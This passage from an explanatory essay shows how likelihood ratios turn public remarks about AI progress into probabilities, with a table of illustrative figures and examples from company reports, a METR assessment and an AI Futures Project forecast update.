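A remark can also have none of these weaknesses. The ratios below are illustrative, like the 90% and 70% above, and all start from the same 20%.

| Kind of remark | Chance of hearing it if true | Chance if false | Ratio | 20% becomes |
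|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round number from a habitual optimist | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 24% |
| Specific figure from someone with the data | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| The same figure, confirmed by outsiders who saw the data | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

The chance of hearing the remark if it's true falls as you move down the table, because people make careful statements less often than loose ones. The ratio still rises because false statements become much rarer.

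A public remark deserves more weight when it names a quantity and a date, because the speaker can then be proved wrong. "Our cost per task fell 80% this year" is riskier to say falsely than "AI is getting so much cheaper", especially in a document that investors could sue over.

A remark deserves more weight when making it could hurt the speaker. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress is a good example, since a company competing for staff and attention gains little by saying so. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its own threshold is harder to interpret. It exposed the company to its own safety rules and to the liability that comes with a prospectus, but investors may like hearing that progress has doubled.

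Outside confirmation deserves the most weight, and forecasters have treated it that way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The forecasts were for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. After the update, all the members thought it would probably happen in 2027.

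METR's finding justified a large update on how fast Anthropic is moving now. It is less clear that it justified such a large update on the forecast date, which also depends on whether the acceleration compounds, and METR didn't measure that. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubt these would change the main conclusion. The confirmation was also partial, with most of the key evidence redacted. A forecaster should give a confirmed remark full weight on what outsiders checked, and apply the ordinary ratio to anything the speaker or the audience adds.
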